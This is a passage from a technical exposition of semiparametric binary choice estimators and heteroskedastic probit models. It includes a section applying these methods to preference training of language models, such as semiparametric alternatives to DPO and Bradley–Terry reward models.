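E[ (y − G)·G'/(G(1 − G))·(x − E[x | x'β]) ] = 0.

Now suppose that the estimated curve is G + e, where e is a small error that depends on the index. Using it in place of G in the residual y − G changes the left-hand side by

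−E[ e·G'/(G(1 − G))·(x − E[x | x'β]) ].

This is zero because, among people with the same index, everything before the last bracket is constant and the bracket averages to zero. Errors in the other parts of the condition, such as the slope G', also have no first-order effect, because they multiply y − G, which averages to zero at every x. Only products of two errors remain. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, their product shrinks faster than 1/√n and is negligible compared with the ordinary sampling error.

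A logit lacks this protection because its curve stays fixed as b changes. As a result, x itself replaces the last bracket, and an error in the link affects the coefficients. Under Ruud's condition, E[x | x'β] is linear in the index, so the error affects only the constant and the common scale of the coefficients.

An estimator is root-n consistent if its estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so that four times as many observations halve it. Manski's maximum score estimator, which makes weaker assumptions about the model's error term, needs eight times as many. Two estimators can share the same rate and still differ in variance. Gary Chamberlain in 1986 and Cosslett in 1987 worked out the smallest variance possible when G is unknown, called the semiparametric efficiency bound. It is the counterpart of the Cramér–Rao bound for models with a known distribution. No well-behaved estimator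 that works for every smooth G can have a lower variance in large samples. Klein and Spady's estimator reaches the bound, as does a version of Ichimura's that weights each observation by the inverse of its variance, G(1 − G), but Han's generally does not.

The bound is the inverse of an information matrix,

E[ G'²/(G(1 − G))·(x − E[x | x'β])(x − E[x | x'β])' ],

for the coefficients that the analyst has not fixed, divided by n. Only differences between people with the same index count towards it. An analyst who knows G can also learn from differences along the index, and in general this makes the estimates more precise. But if Ruud's condition holds, the advantage disappears for ratios of coefficients. A probit has to estimate its own constant and scale, and doing so uses up exactly the variation that is linear in the index. With normally distributed attributes, then, an analyst who estimates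 ratios in a large sample loses nothing by not knowing G, and also has little to gain, because a misspecified probit gets the ratios right anyway.

### Accuracy in simulations and real data

Klein and Spady tested their semiparametric estimator on samples of only 100 people. In the design, as Wang and Zhou describe it, one attribute had a skewed distribution (a truncated chi-squared), the other had a truncated normal distribution, and the errors were normal, so probit was the correct model. Over 1,000 samples, the variance of the first coefficient was 0.0153 for the semiparametric estimator and 0.0120 for probit. The semiparametric estimator was therefore 78% as efficient as probit, which would have needed only about 78 people to match the precision that the semiparametric estimator achieved with 100. Klein and Spady describe such losses as modest and report good small-sample behaviour in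 their other designs.

Cosslett's comparison shows how probit performs when its assumption of normal errors is wrong. It used two attributes, with true coefficients of 1 and −2, and three error distributions: normal, a fat-tailed mixture of two normals, and a skewed mixture. The table gives the root mean squared error of the second coefficient, as reported by Wang and Zhou, in samples of 1,000 with the first coefficient fixed at 1.

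| Attributes | Error | Probit | Han | Cosslett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Normal | Fat-tailed | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Normal | Skewed | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Exponential | Normal | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Exponential | Fat-tailed | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Exponential | Skewed | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

With normal attributes, probit performs well under every error distribution, as Ruud's result predicts. With exponential attributes and skewed errors, its average estimate is −2.57 when the true value is −2, and more data would not remove that bias. Han's estimator is off by only 0.05 on average, but it needs a large enough sample to be more accurate than probit. In samples of 250 from the same design, the root mean squared error is 1.24 for probit and 1.32 for Han's estimator, because Han's estimates vary so much that avoiding the bias does not reduce the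 overall error.

Ichimura ran the same design with the least squares estimator. With exponential attributes, its error was 0.53 when probit was correct, compared with 0.35 for probit. When the error distribution was skewed, its error was 0.69, compared with 1.24 for probit. Ichimura warns that these figures are not directly comparable with Cosslett's, because the two studies searched for the best coefficients in different ways. *Finite Sample Performance of Semiparametric Binary Choice Estimators* also finds that Ichimura's and Klein and Spady's estimators do moderately worse than the parametric estimator when the parametric model is correct, and better when it is not.

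The largest of these studies, *A Simplified Klein–Spady Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (Hjertstrand, Proctor and Westerlund, 2025), covers 180 combinations of attributes, errors, choice shares and sample sizes. In samples of 1,500, with searches starting from linear regression coefficients, the median error across the designs in which probit was wrong was 0.165 for Klein and Spady's estimator and 0.252 for probit. Where probit was correct, the median errors were 0.112 for Klein and Spady's estimator and 0.126 for probit, but this does not show that the semiparametric estimator beats a correct probit. Probit's median error fell to 0.074 when the search started from the true coefficients, and since a probit likelihood has a single peak, the difference must come from searches that stopped early.

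Horowitz compares a semiparametric model with probit using real data on 1,100 German manufacturers of investment goods. The outcome is whether a firm realised an innovation in a given product category in 1989. Both models fix the coefficient of employment in that category at 1. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Attribute | Semiparametric | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in the whole firm | 0.032 (0.028) | 0.516 (0.242) |
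| Capacity utilisation | 0.346 (0.078) | 0.520 (0.163) |
| Expects rising demand | 1.732 (0.509) | 1.895 (0.387) |

The two models give similar estimates for demand but not for firm size. In the probit model, employment in the whole firm has half the weight of employment in the product category, and the estimate is statistically significant. In the semiparametric model, its weight is about 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probit estimate therefore suggests that large firms innovate more, while the semiparametric estimate gives no clear evidence that they do. The example supports Horowitz and Savin's case against assuming a link, but the true coefficients are unknown, and the gap is only about two of probit's standard errors.

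### Why few analysts use these estimators

*Indirect Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models* (Westerlund and Hjertstrand, 2014) describes Klein and Spady's estimator as theoretically appealing but difficult to implement, and so not very attractive for applied work. One difficulty is choosing the bandwidth. If it is too small, the estimated curve follows noise in individual choices, and if it is too large, the curve flattens out. Theory says how fast the bandwidth should shrink as the sample grows, but not what it should be in a given sample. Hjertstrand and colleagues tried cross-validation, a standard way to choose the bandwidth from the data, and in most of their experiments it made the errors 10 to 100 times larger. The theory also calls for special kernels that reduce bias by giving some people negative weight, which can push estimated probabilities below 0 or above 1. Many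 analysts use ordinary kernels instead, although the theory then no longer covers their estimates.

Finding the best coefficients is a more serious problem. A logit likelihood is concave, so a search that keeps increasing it will reach the maximum. Klein and Spady's likelihood can have several local maxima, and Cosslett's and Han's objectives are step functions, which have no slope to guide the search. Hjertstrand and colleagues started the search at five times the size of the true coefficients, which were all 1 or −1. In samples of 1,500, the median error was 5.9, so the search had hardly moved towards the true values.

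The same thing happened with real data on whether 661 children and adolescents saved money. The coefficient on maths grades, relative to that on impatience, was −0.32 from one starting point and 0.88 from another. Both were significant at the 1% level by the usual test, which assumes that the search has found the highest peak. An analyst could get almost any result by choosing where to start. Hjertstrand and colleagues propose a simpler estimator that gives stable answers, but the formula for its curve uses only the indices. Because it ignores the choices, it estimates how the index is distributed across people rather than the link.

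The search gets harder with more attributes, and Wang and Zhou knew of no earlier simulation with more than two. Computers have improved since 1995, but every evaluation of the likelihood still compares each person with everyone else, which means about 50 million pairs for 10,000 people.

Some estimators avoid the search altogether. The average partial effects of the attributes are E[G'(x'β)]·β, so they are proportional to β, and an analyst who can estimate average slopes without a model has the ratios. If f is the density of the attributes, weighting the slopes by f and integrating by parts gives

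E[f(x)·G'(x'β)]·β = −2·E[y·∂f(x)/∂x].

Computing the right-hand side requires estimating the density but no search. Horowitz notes that such direct estimators are not efficient, although one further step can make them efficient. They also require continuous attributes, so dummies need a separate procedure, and they can be imprecise when there are many attributes.

Even a semiparametric model that fits well can forecast choices only within the sample's range of index values, because G is estimated only there. As Powell points out, a parametric model can predict choices for attributes outside the range of the data. If a fare cut would raise the index above any value in the sample, a logit still gives a forecast, based on the assumed tail of the logistic curve, but a semiparametric model gives none. The semiparametric model can still forecast demand for a new combination of fare and journey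 time if the index of that combination lies within the observed range.

### More than two options

When travellers have more than two options, their choices depend on several indices. Greene's survey of travel between Sydney and Melbourne covered four modes, so the probability of taking the train is an unknown function of three differences in utility. *Semiparametric Maximum Profile Likelihood Estimation of Polytomous and Sequential Choice Models* (Lee, 1989) extended Klein and Spady's method to this case. For each candidate b, the analyst computes every traveller's three indices, estimates the share choosing each mode among travellers for whom all three are similar, and uses these shares to calculate the likelihood. The estimate is the b that maximises this likelihood, and it is root-n consistent. The method does not impose independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it allows a better bus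 service to take most of its new passengers from the train.

Lee's estimator reaches the efficiency bound if the analyst assumes only that the error distribution depends on the attributes through the indices. *Simple Estimators for Invertible Index Models* (Ahn, Ichimura and colleagues, 2015) explains that a more precise estimator may exist if the errors are fully independent of the attributes. Independence implies, for example, that a small rise in the bus's utility takes as many passengers from the train as an equal rise in the train's utility takes from the bus, and Lee's estimator does not use this restriction. With two options, the efficiency bound is the same under both assumptions.

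The smoothing is also more demanding, because few of Greene's 210 travellers will have three similar indices. Ahn and colleagues offer a method that is easier to compute and resembles the comparison of the $25 and $10 trains. They first estimate each person's choice probabilities directly from the attributes, without using an index. They then look for pairs of people, i and j, with nearly equal probabilities. If the unknown function is invertible, equal probabilities mean equal indices, so

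(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)β = 0,

where each row of X lists the attributes of one option relative to the reference option. Averaging the products (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)'(Xᵢ − Xⱼ) over such pairs gives a matrix that turns β into zero, and the estimate is the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is closest to zero. Computing it takes one standard matrix operation, with no search and no starting values. But the initial estimates of the choice probabilities are fully nonparametric, so their precision deteriorates quickly as the number of attributes grows.

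## Unknown error distributions in preference-trained language models

The semiparametric estimators in the previous section work poorly with more than a few attributes, and a language model has billions of weights. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) nevertheless adapts three of them to preference training. This is possible because a developer needs only the policy, whereas an economist wants the coefficients. Many settings of the weights can therefore fit the data equally well without causing a problem, as long as they all give the same policy.

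### From a policy to a single-index model

Suppose people prefer response a to response b, for the same prompt, with probability G(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the true reward and G is an unknown increasing link. The developer wants the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over prompts, is at most κ. This replaces the penalty described earlier with a budget, but the formula for the best policy π* stays the same, except that τ now takes whatever value exactly uses up the budget. Let h(a) = log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)). As in the derivation of DPO, the difference in reward is then

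r(a) − r(b) = τ·(h(a) − h(b)).

The choice probability is therefore

P(a beats b) = G(τ·(h(a) − h(b))) = Ψ(h(a) − h(b)), with Ψ(v) = G(τv).

Since G is unknown, Ψ is also an unknown increasing function, and τ no longer appears separately. This is the single-index model with h(a) − h(b) in place of x'β. DPO instead fixes the link at Ψ(v) = σ(τv).

To use this result, the developer searches the policies the network can represent for the one whose log-ratios best explain the choices. Kallus assumes that the network can represent π*. If it cannot, the choices still follow a single-index model, but the true index lies outside the set the developer is searching. Different learners may then converge to different policies, and Kallus gives no guarantee for any of them.

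The budget matters because choices can't reveal the scale of the reward. With a fixed τ, doubling every reward would change the optimal policy, but with a fixed budget τ doubles too and the policy stays the same. After training a policy π_θ, the developer therefore rescales it to

π_c(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^(1−c) · π_θ(a)^c,

and picks the c at which the average divergence equals κ. This takes a sample of prompts but no further comparisons. A language model produces text token by token, so in practice Kallus mixes the two models' scores for each next token, which only approximates the formula.

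The same ambiguity exists in ordinary DPO. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the temperature in DPO's loss equals the KL penalty divided by the spread of the annotators' errors. A developer who sets the temperature to 0.1 may be applying a weak penalty with careful annotators or a stronger one with careless annotators.

### Measuring reward gaps with three responses

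When the link is unknown, any increasing transformation of an index that fits the choices also fits them, because the link can undo the transformation. Without another restriction, the data would identify only the order of the gaps between responses, but optimizing a policy under a KL budget requires their ratios. The ratios can be recovered because gaps add up, so the gap between the best and worst of three responses is the sum of the two smaller gaps.

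In the earlier three-option example, B beats A 60% of the time and C beats B 90% of the time. If we add a response D that beats B 60% of the time and A 90% of the time, D's lead over B equals B's lead over A, so D's lead over A is twice B's. C's lead over B equals D's lead over A, since both give 90%, so it is also twice B's lead over A. This is the true ratio, and we can find it without knowing the shape of the link.

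Kallus's proof generalises this. Suppose two policies explain the choices equally well, with indices t and m(t) for some increasing function m. Both indices must add up over any three responses, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

for all the gaps u and v that occur. This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions are m(u) = a·u with a positive. The two implied rewards then differ only by a common factor and a constant for each prompt, neither of which affects the policy at a fixed budget.

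The gaps have to cover a continuous range for this to work. With A, B and C alone, any scores that put C further above B than B is above A fit the three win rates perfectly. Different prompts can supply the range of gaps, but this relies on the assumption that they all share one link. If annotators are noisier on some prompts than on others, a 60% win rate means a small gap on one prompt and a larger gap on another, and the steps no longer have a common length. Preference datasets also tend to compare each response only once, so the network has to infer most of the relevant win rates from similar prompts.

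### Three learners

Kallus's first learner, PSPO, follows Cosslett. PSPO computes the index of every comparison under the current policy and fits a non-decreasing curve to the choices. It then holds the curve fixed while it adjusts the policy for some steps, and refits the curve. Kallus proves that the best-fitting policy converges to π*, but does not give a rate of convergence. The fitted curve has jumps, which make training erratic.

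OSPO follows Klein and Spady and estimates the curve by kernel regression of the choices on the index. As with their estimator, small errors in the curve have no first-order effect on the result. But the estimated curve does not have to increase with the index, so an index and its negative fit equally well. A policy built on the wrong one would favour the worst responses. Kallus fixes the sign after training by checking whether people tend to choose the responses that the index ranks higher.

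RSPO follows Han and needs no curve. Let s_i be the index of comparison i in favour of the response that won. If the link is symmetric, the developer can list any comparison in either order, so take comparison i with its winner first and comparison j with its loser first. Their indices are s_i and −s_j. Han's criterion counts how often the comparison won by the first-listed response has the higher index, which here means s_i + s_j > 0. Kallus replaces this count with the smooth loss

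Σ log(1 + exp(−(s_i + s_j))), summing over all i and j.

DPO's loss, with its temperature set to 1, is Σ log(1 + exp(−s_i)). The new version is therefore DPO applied to pairs of comparisons, so a batch of 16 comparisons yields 256 terms. However, the smooth loss brings back a logistic curve, and Kallus's convergence rate for RSPO applies to the count, not to this loss.

For simple sets of policies, the errors of OSPO and RSPO both shrink at close to the logit's rate of 1/√n. The guarantees differ for more flexible sets. In one case that Kallus works out, the error shrinks like n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error would take 16 times as many comparisons with OSPO and about 4,000 times as many with RSPO. All these results assume that training finds the best policy in the set, which nobody can ensure for a neural network.

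### Two experiments with simulated choices

Kallus's synthetic experiment has no language in it. Each context is a list of 20 normally distributed numbers, and the policy picks one of 10 actions. A randomly chosen neural network defines the true reward, and the simulated annotators choose according to the link

G(v) = ½σ(4(v − d)) + ½σ(4(v + d)).

With d = 0 this is a logistic curve. With a larger d, annotators behave as if a coin toss decided which response gets a bonus of d. At d = 1.5, the largest value tested, they choose the better response about 56% of the time when the reward gap is 1, 94% when it is 2 and over 99% when it is 3. These figures are close to the 60%, 90% and 99% in the three-option example. Kallus trained each method on 1,000 comparisons, repeated the experiment 1,000 times, and measured the true reward of the policies at a KL budget of 0.2.

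All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As d grew, DPO's reward fell. RSPO's reward stayed high for small d and then fell too, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. PSPO's reward was lower than OSPO's and declined slightly. The decline probably reflects a loss of information, since a link that is flat near zero makes close comparisons almost random. OSPO had the highest reward at every d. In a large sample, no method should beat DPO when the link is logistic, as DPO assumes, but these networks have about 2,000 weights and were trained on 1,000 comparisons, so large-sample theory is a poor guide to small differences between the methods.

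The other experiment uses a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Kallus first trained it lightly on UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with rated responses, to get a reference model, which then wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the responses. Kallus treated those scores as the true reward, scaled the differences to a standard deviation of 1, and simulated choices with the same kind of link, without the factor of 4.

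At a KL budget of 0.5, the methods again did about equally well with a logistic link. As the link moved further from logistic, DPO again lost reward, and the three semiparametric learners lost less. PSPO and OSPO gave noisy results and RSPO was the most stable of the three, unlike in the synthetic experiment.

This is weak evidence about language models. Each of the four replications made 25 updates on a total of 400 comparisons, and Kallus evaluated the policies on 64 prompts and advises reading the results only qualitatively. Dropping the factor of 4 also makes the link much less unusual. At d = 1.5 it stays within two percentage points of a logistic curve with a gentler slope, which DPO can match by shrinking its index. A shift of that size therefore hardly tests what happens when the link's shape is wrong.

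Both experiments show that DPO can lose reward when the link has a shape that Kallus specified, but they don't measure the shape of human error because no person made any of the choices. Simulated comparisons can also mix the effects of the error distribution's shape with those of its scale. In *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), a Bradley–Terry fit got one item's score wrong by more than 0.16 when the errors were not standard logistic, while a semiparametric estimator had almost no bias. But one of those error distributions was also logistic, with a different spread, which changes only the units of the scores.

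### When the order of the rewards is enough

A developer can avoid the problem by using the reward only to rank responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks any two responses in the same order as the true reward. Their only assumption about the link is that annotators are right more often when the gap in true reward is larger. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would then suffice, because in their view it changes the predicted choice probabilities but not the result of optimisation.

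That is true of best-of-n selection but not of KL-regularised training. In the three-option example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, and the Bradley–Terry fit, which uses the wrong link, gives 0, 0.538 and 3.145. The table shows how often the optimal policy produces each option if the reference model produces all three equally often.

| Rewards and rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
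| True rewards, τ = 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Fitted rewards, τ = 1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Fitted rewards, same KL divergence as the first row | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

Best-of-n picks C whenever C is among the candidates, with either set of rewards. At τ = 1, the fitted rewards move the policy too far from the reference, to a divergence of 0.69 instead of 0.57. A KL budget removes that part of the error. The rest comes from the distorted ratio of the gaps, which here lowers the average true reward only from 2.646 to 2.640.

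The distorted ratio does more harm when prompts share a KL budget. Suppose two equally common prompts have two responses each, with true reward gaps of 1 and 2. The better responses win 60% and 90% of comparisons, so fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives gaps of 0.41 and 2.20. At the KL budget that τ = 1 would use with the true rewards, the ideal policy gives the better response 73% of the time on the first prompt and 88% on the second. The fitted rewards lead to 61% and 92%, because too much of the budget goes to the prompt with the larger gap. The resulting improvement over the reference model is about 4% smaller than the ideal policy's.

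Other uses of a reward differ in the same way.

| Use | What the reward must get right |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | The order of responses to the same prompt |
| Training with a fixed KL budget | The ratios of gaps, within and between prompts |
| Training with a fixed τ | The gaps themselves, relative to τ |
| Adding two rewards, such as helpfulness and safety | The gaps in both, in a common unit |
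| Rejecting responses below a threshold | The level, which comparisons within a prompt cannot identify |

Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee for order consistency, but it is too weak to be useful with realistic annotators. Even if only 5% of labels are wrong and the model's order is perfect, the guarantee is only that the model orders at least about a tenth of pairs correctly, while random guessing would order half of them correctly. A simpler argument supports their claim better. If, for every pair, annotators favour the better response more than half the time, then with unlimited data the order that agrees with the most labels is the true one.

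Their proposed alternative to Bradley–Terry is an ordinary classifier that predicts from a single response whether that response won its comparison. The classifier's output serves as the reward. The win-count argument from the Bradley–Terry example explains why this can work. If the opponents come from the same language model, a response's chance of beating a random opponent rises with its true reward for any increasing link function. The classifier can therefore rank the responses to a prompt correctly, but the gaps between its scores depend on the opponents as well as on the rewards.

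Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models labelled the training comparisons. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the model that had supplied the labels scored the pick. The classifiers generally did better, with training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. When the researchers varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, Bradley–Terry did better only when less than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Comparing responses to different prompts also helped, mostly where responses to the same prompt were of similar quality.

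The simulated annotators made errors according to a logistic curve, so the Bradley–Terry link was correct in every run, and these results don't show that a wrong link hurts best-of-n. Where the Bradley–Terry models did worse than the classifiers, the cause must have been something else, such as how noisy labels in limited data affect the two kinds of model.

### Evidence from real comparisons

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the Bradley–Terry assumption in reward models and tests them on standard benchmarks. Its model gives each response a probability distribution over a scale of ratings, and the predicted chance that one response wins is the chance that its rating is higher. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every response's score has a Gumbel distribution with the same spread. The best version averaged 68.9% accuracy over three benchmarks,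 against 64.3% for a Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek. But on PPE Preference, which consists of people's choices between chatbot answers, the Bradley–Terry model scored 68.3%, the highest of any model listed, and the best new model scored 65.3%. The two kinds of model started from different language models, so the error assumption may explain little of either gap. Accuracy also measures only whether a model puts the responses in the right order.

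A cleaner test of the link on real data comes from sport. In *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, Yamasaki (2026) alternates between fitting the players' scores and fitting a non-decreasing link, much as PSPO does. On results from Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's tennis, learning the link could improve both the predicted win probabilities and the rankings. Yamasaki mentions chatbot comparisons as a similar problem but does not test them. None of these studies fits both a fixed link and a learned one to the same human judgements of language-model responses, so they do not show how far real annotators depart from the logistic curve.

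For some synthetic datasets the answer is known in advance. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two separate distributions, p₊ and p₋, independently of each other. A developer can arrange this by having a strong model write all the winners and a weak model all the losers. The reward is then

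r(a) = log(p₊(a)/p₋(a)),

which measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response. The link is correct by construction, but the reward reflects people's values only as far as the difference between the two models does.

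## When the error variance differs across choices

The semiparametric estimators allow an error distribution of any shape, but like a logit, they can still give wrong estimates when some choices are noisier than others.

In linear regression, unequal noise does little harm. Suppose that researchers could observe y*, the utility difference itself, and regress it on the attributes. Extra noise at some values of x would scatter the observations more widely, but their average would still be x'β. The coefficients would still converge to β, and only the standard errors would need correcting. In choice data, researchers see only whether y* is positive. If the error is normal with standard deviation s(x), the probability of that is

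P(option 1 | x) = Φ(x'β/s(x)),

so the noise changes the average outcome too. Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, showed that a probit that assumes constant variance is then inconsistent. Its coefficients converge to the wrong values, and the usual formula for their variance is wrong as well.

### A benefit that looks like a cost

Suppose the index in favour of the train is 1 and the standard deviation of the error is 1, so that Φ(1), or 84%, of travellers take the train. The railway then introduces a loyalty scheme, which raises the index to 1.5 but is so hard to value that it also doubles the standard deviation to 2. The share taking the train falls to Φ(1.5/2), or 77%. A probit with a dummy for the scheme fits both shares perfectly, with a constant of 1 and a coefficient of −0.25, although the true coefficient is 0.5.

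The probit correctly shows that the scheme loses the railway seven passengers in a hundred and that most travellers still take the train, but it wrongly implies that travellers dislike the scheme. This mistake matters if the railway can explain the scheme better. If a clear leaflet brought the standard deviation of the error back to 1, the share taking the train would rise to 93%, but a manager who relied on the probit would abolish the scheme instead.

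Differences in error variance don't change which option the majority chooses, because dividing the index by a positive number never changes its sign. More than half of people choose option 1 exactly when the index is positive, whatever the variance. Maximum score estimation relies only on this fact.

More noise pulls every share towards one half, so the direction of the error depends on which option was ahead. If the index had started at −1 and risen to −0.5, with the same doubling of the noise, the train's share would have risen from 16% to 40%. The probit coefficient would then be 0.75, which overstates the true benefit of 0.5.

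For a standard deviation of the form s(x) = exp(x'δ), Sarrias (2023), in *Estimating Heteroskedastic and Instrumental Variable Models for Binary Outcome Variables in R*, gives the partial effect of attribute k as

f(x'β/s(x))·(β_k − x'β·δ_k)/s(x),

where f is the slope of the link. An attribute that people like therefore lowers the choice probability wherever x'β·δ_k is larger than β_k. Doubling the noise means δ_k = log 2, or 0.69, which at an index of 1 outweighs the scheme's 0.5.

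This formula also shows what a logit estimates when the attributes are normally distributed. Stein's lemma, which explained the good results in Cramer's simulation, holds for any smooth choice probability. The logit's average partial effects therefore still converge to the true ones, and its coefficients are proportional to them. Averaging the formula over the population shows that the coefficients are proportional to

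A·β − B·δ, with A = E[f/s] and B = E[f·x'β/s].

The estimates mix what people value with what makes their choices noisy. If people usually prefer option 1, an attribute that nobody cares about gets a negative coefficient because it makes the choice harder. The average effects are right, but the ratios of coefficients are wrong.

When the attributes aren't normally distributed, the estimated average effects can be wrong too. In Stata's *Two faces of misspecification in maximum likelihood*, the simulated samples have 10,000 observations, two very skewed attributes and a third that takes four values. All three affect the error variance. The true average partial effect of the first skewed attribute is −0.210, but the ordinary probit estimate is −0.099. The probit estimates for the four-valued attribute, however, are within 0.005 of the true average effects, probably because a model with a dummy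 for each value almost exactly matches the share choosing option 1 at each value. The differences between those shares are the attribute's average effects because it is independent of the other two.

### Robust standard errors

Many analysts respond to heteroskedasticity with robust standard errors, the "sandwich" correction that Greene doubted. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, tested the correction by simulating choices that were noisier for some people than for others, then fitting an ordinary logit to them. The true coefficients were −2 and 1. The table gives results for 1,000 people choosing between two options. The intervals are for the first coefficient and should contain the true value 80% of the time.

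| Differences in noise | Logit converges to | Coverage, ordinary errors | Coverage, robust errors | Coverage, model with unequal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | −1.64 and 0.90 | 9% | 12% | 80% |
| Medium | −1.13 and 0.74 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Strong | −0.86 and 0.63 | 0% | 0% | 78% |

More data make the intervals worse, because the intervals narrow around the wrong number. With 100 people and mild differences, the ordinary interval still contained the true value 64% of the time. The robust intervals do work for the pseudo-true value, containing it in 82% to 88% of samples of 1,000, compared with 68% to 76% for the ordinary ones. The second coefficient was distorted less than the first, so their ratio also changed, from −2 to about −1.4 in the last row.

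The signs were right in every case. When Guggisberg set the first coefficient to zero, tests at the 20% level rejected that true value in 18% to 24% of samples, about as often as they should. Guggisberg also proves that a misspecified logit recovers the signs under conditions he describes as easily satisfied. The loyalty scheme must violate those conditions, since its sign comes out wrong. The results differ because the attribute itself creates the noise in the loyalty example, whereas in Guggisberg's simulations the noise varies from person to person.

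A simple case shows why this matters. If a person's noise is unrelated to the attributes they face, averaging over people gives

P(option 1 | x) = E[F(x'β/s)] = G(x'β),

where the expectation is over s. Each person's probability rises with the index, so the average does too. The result is a single-index model with an unknown link, and Ruud's condition then protects both signs and ratios. Guggisberg's ratios moved, so the simulated data cannot have met these requirements exactly, but the signs survived anyway. No such averaging is possible when the noise depends on x.

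### Modelling the variance

The most direct remedy is to estimate the variance along with the coefficients. A heteroskedastic probit assumes that

P(option 1 | x, z) = Φ(x'β/exp(z'γ)),

where z lists the variables that might affect the noise and may overlap with x. The heteroskedastic logit replaces Φ with the logistic function. The list z contains no constant, because a constant would only rescale β. Maximum likelihood estimates β and γ together, and the ordinary probit is the special case γ = 0, which the analyst can test. In Stata's simulation, the heteroskedastic probit put the average effect at −0.210, exactly the true value.

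To see how choices can reveal the noise, suppose that the railway also offers some travellers a discount that adds 0.5 to the index.

| | No scheme | Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Full fare | 84% | 77% |
| Discount | 93% | 84% |

Applying the inverse of Φ to the shares gives probit indices of 1 and 1.5 without the scheme, and 0.75 and 1 with it. The discount raises the index by 0.5 without the scheme and by 0.25 with it. If a discount is worth the same to everyone, the scheme must have doubled the noise. Multiplying 0.75 by 2 gives the true index of 1.5, and subtracting the index of 1 without the scheme gives the scheme's true benefit of 0.5.

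But the same four shares would arise if the noise were constant, travellers disliked the scheme by 0.25, and those who had it cared half as much about discounts. More data would not distinguish the two explanations. Keele and Park (2006) point out in *Difficult Choices* that a heteroskedastic probit is equivalent to a probit with constant noise and the nonlinear index x'β/exp(z'γ). Researchers can estimate the mean and variance of a continuous outcome separately, but a binary outcome has only a probability. They have to infer the noise variance from how that probability changes, which requires assuming the form of the index.

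A wrong link can therefore look like unequal variance. In *The Problem with Testing for Heteroskedasticity in Probit Models*, Rainey simulated a million choices from an ordinary logit with one attribute and constant noise, then fitted a heteroskedastic probit. The estimated noise fell as the attribute rose (coefficient −0.208, z = −14), because changing the variance bent the normal curve into a logistic one. In a second simulation, the noise was again constant but utility depended on the square of the attribute, and the estimates again showed unequal variance. Giles (2015) considers it especially important to test logit and probit models for heteroskedasticity, and provides code for Davidson and MacKinnon's 1984 test. Such tests are still useful after Rainey's examples, but rejection shows only that something in the model is wrong, which may not be the variance.

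The heteroskedastic probit can also be unreliable when its assumptions are true. In Keele and Park's simulations with 1,000 observations, the estimates varied 16% to 27% more than their standard errors implied, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% to 86% of the time. Keele and Park also reanalysed Alvarez and Brehm (1995), which introduced these models to political science and examined whether conflicting values make people's opinions on abortion more variable. The measure of value conflict was significant for five of seven survey questions in the original analysis, but for only three after Keele and Park recomputed the standard errors by resampling the data.

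Keele and Park conclude that a poor model of the variance can be worse than none. In their simulations, ignoring the heteroskedasticity halved the coefficients on the two attributes. Modeling the variance but replacing one of the variables that determine it with a close proxy (a correlation of 0.9) made the coefficients 36% too small. A weaker proxy (0.7) made them 56% too small, and leaving the variable out made them about 65% too small. In each case both coefficients shrank by nearly the same proportion, as expected when the attributes are normal and independent of the noise, so their ratio was right. Ignoring the heteroskedasticity here would therefore not have distorted an estimate of the value of an hour, which depends only on that ratio.

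### Comparing two groups or data sets

Analysts often combine choices from different sources, such as a survey about hypothetical trips and a record of real ones. People may have the same tastes in both but choose more carefully in one. To allow for this, Swait and Louviere proposed in 1993 that analysts fit a logit to each data set separately, and then fit one model to both, with common coefficients and a single extra parameter that multiplies all of them in the second data set. This parameter is the relative scale, the ratio of the two error standard deviations. With K coefficients, the separate models have 2K parameters in total and the pooled model has K + 1. If the pooled model fits almost as well, a likelihood-ratio test does not reject the hypothesis that the two sources differ only in noise.

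Suppose the coefficients are −0.05 per dollar and −1 per hour in the first source, and −0.025 and −0.5 in the second. A relative scale of one half explains the difference, and an hour is worth $20 in both. If the second source instead had −0.025 and −0.75, an hour would be worth $30 in that source, and no single scale could explain the difference.

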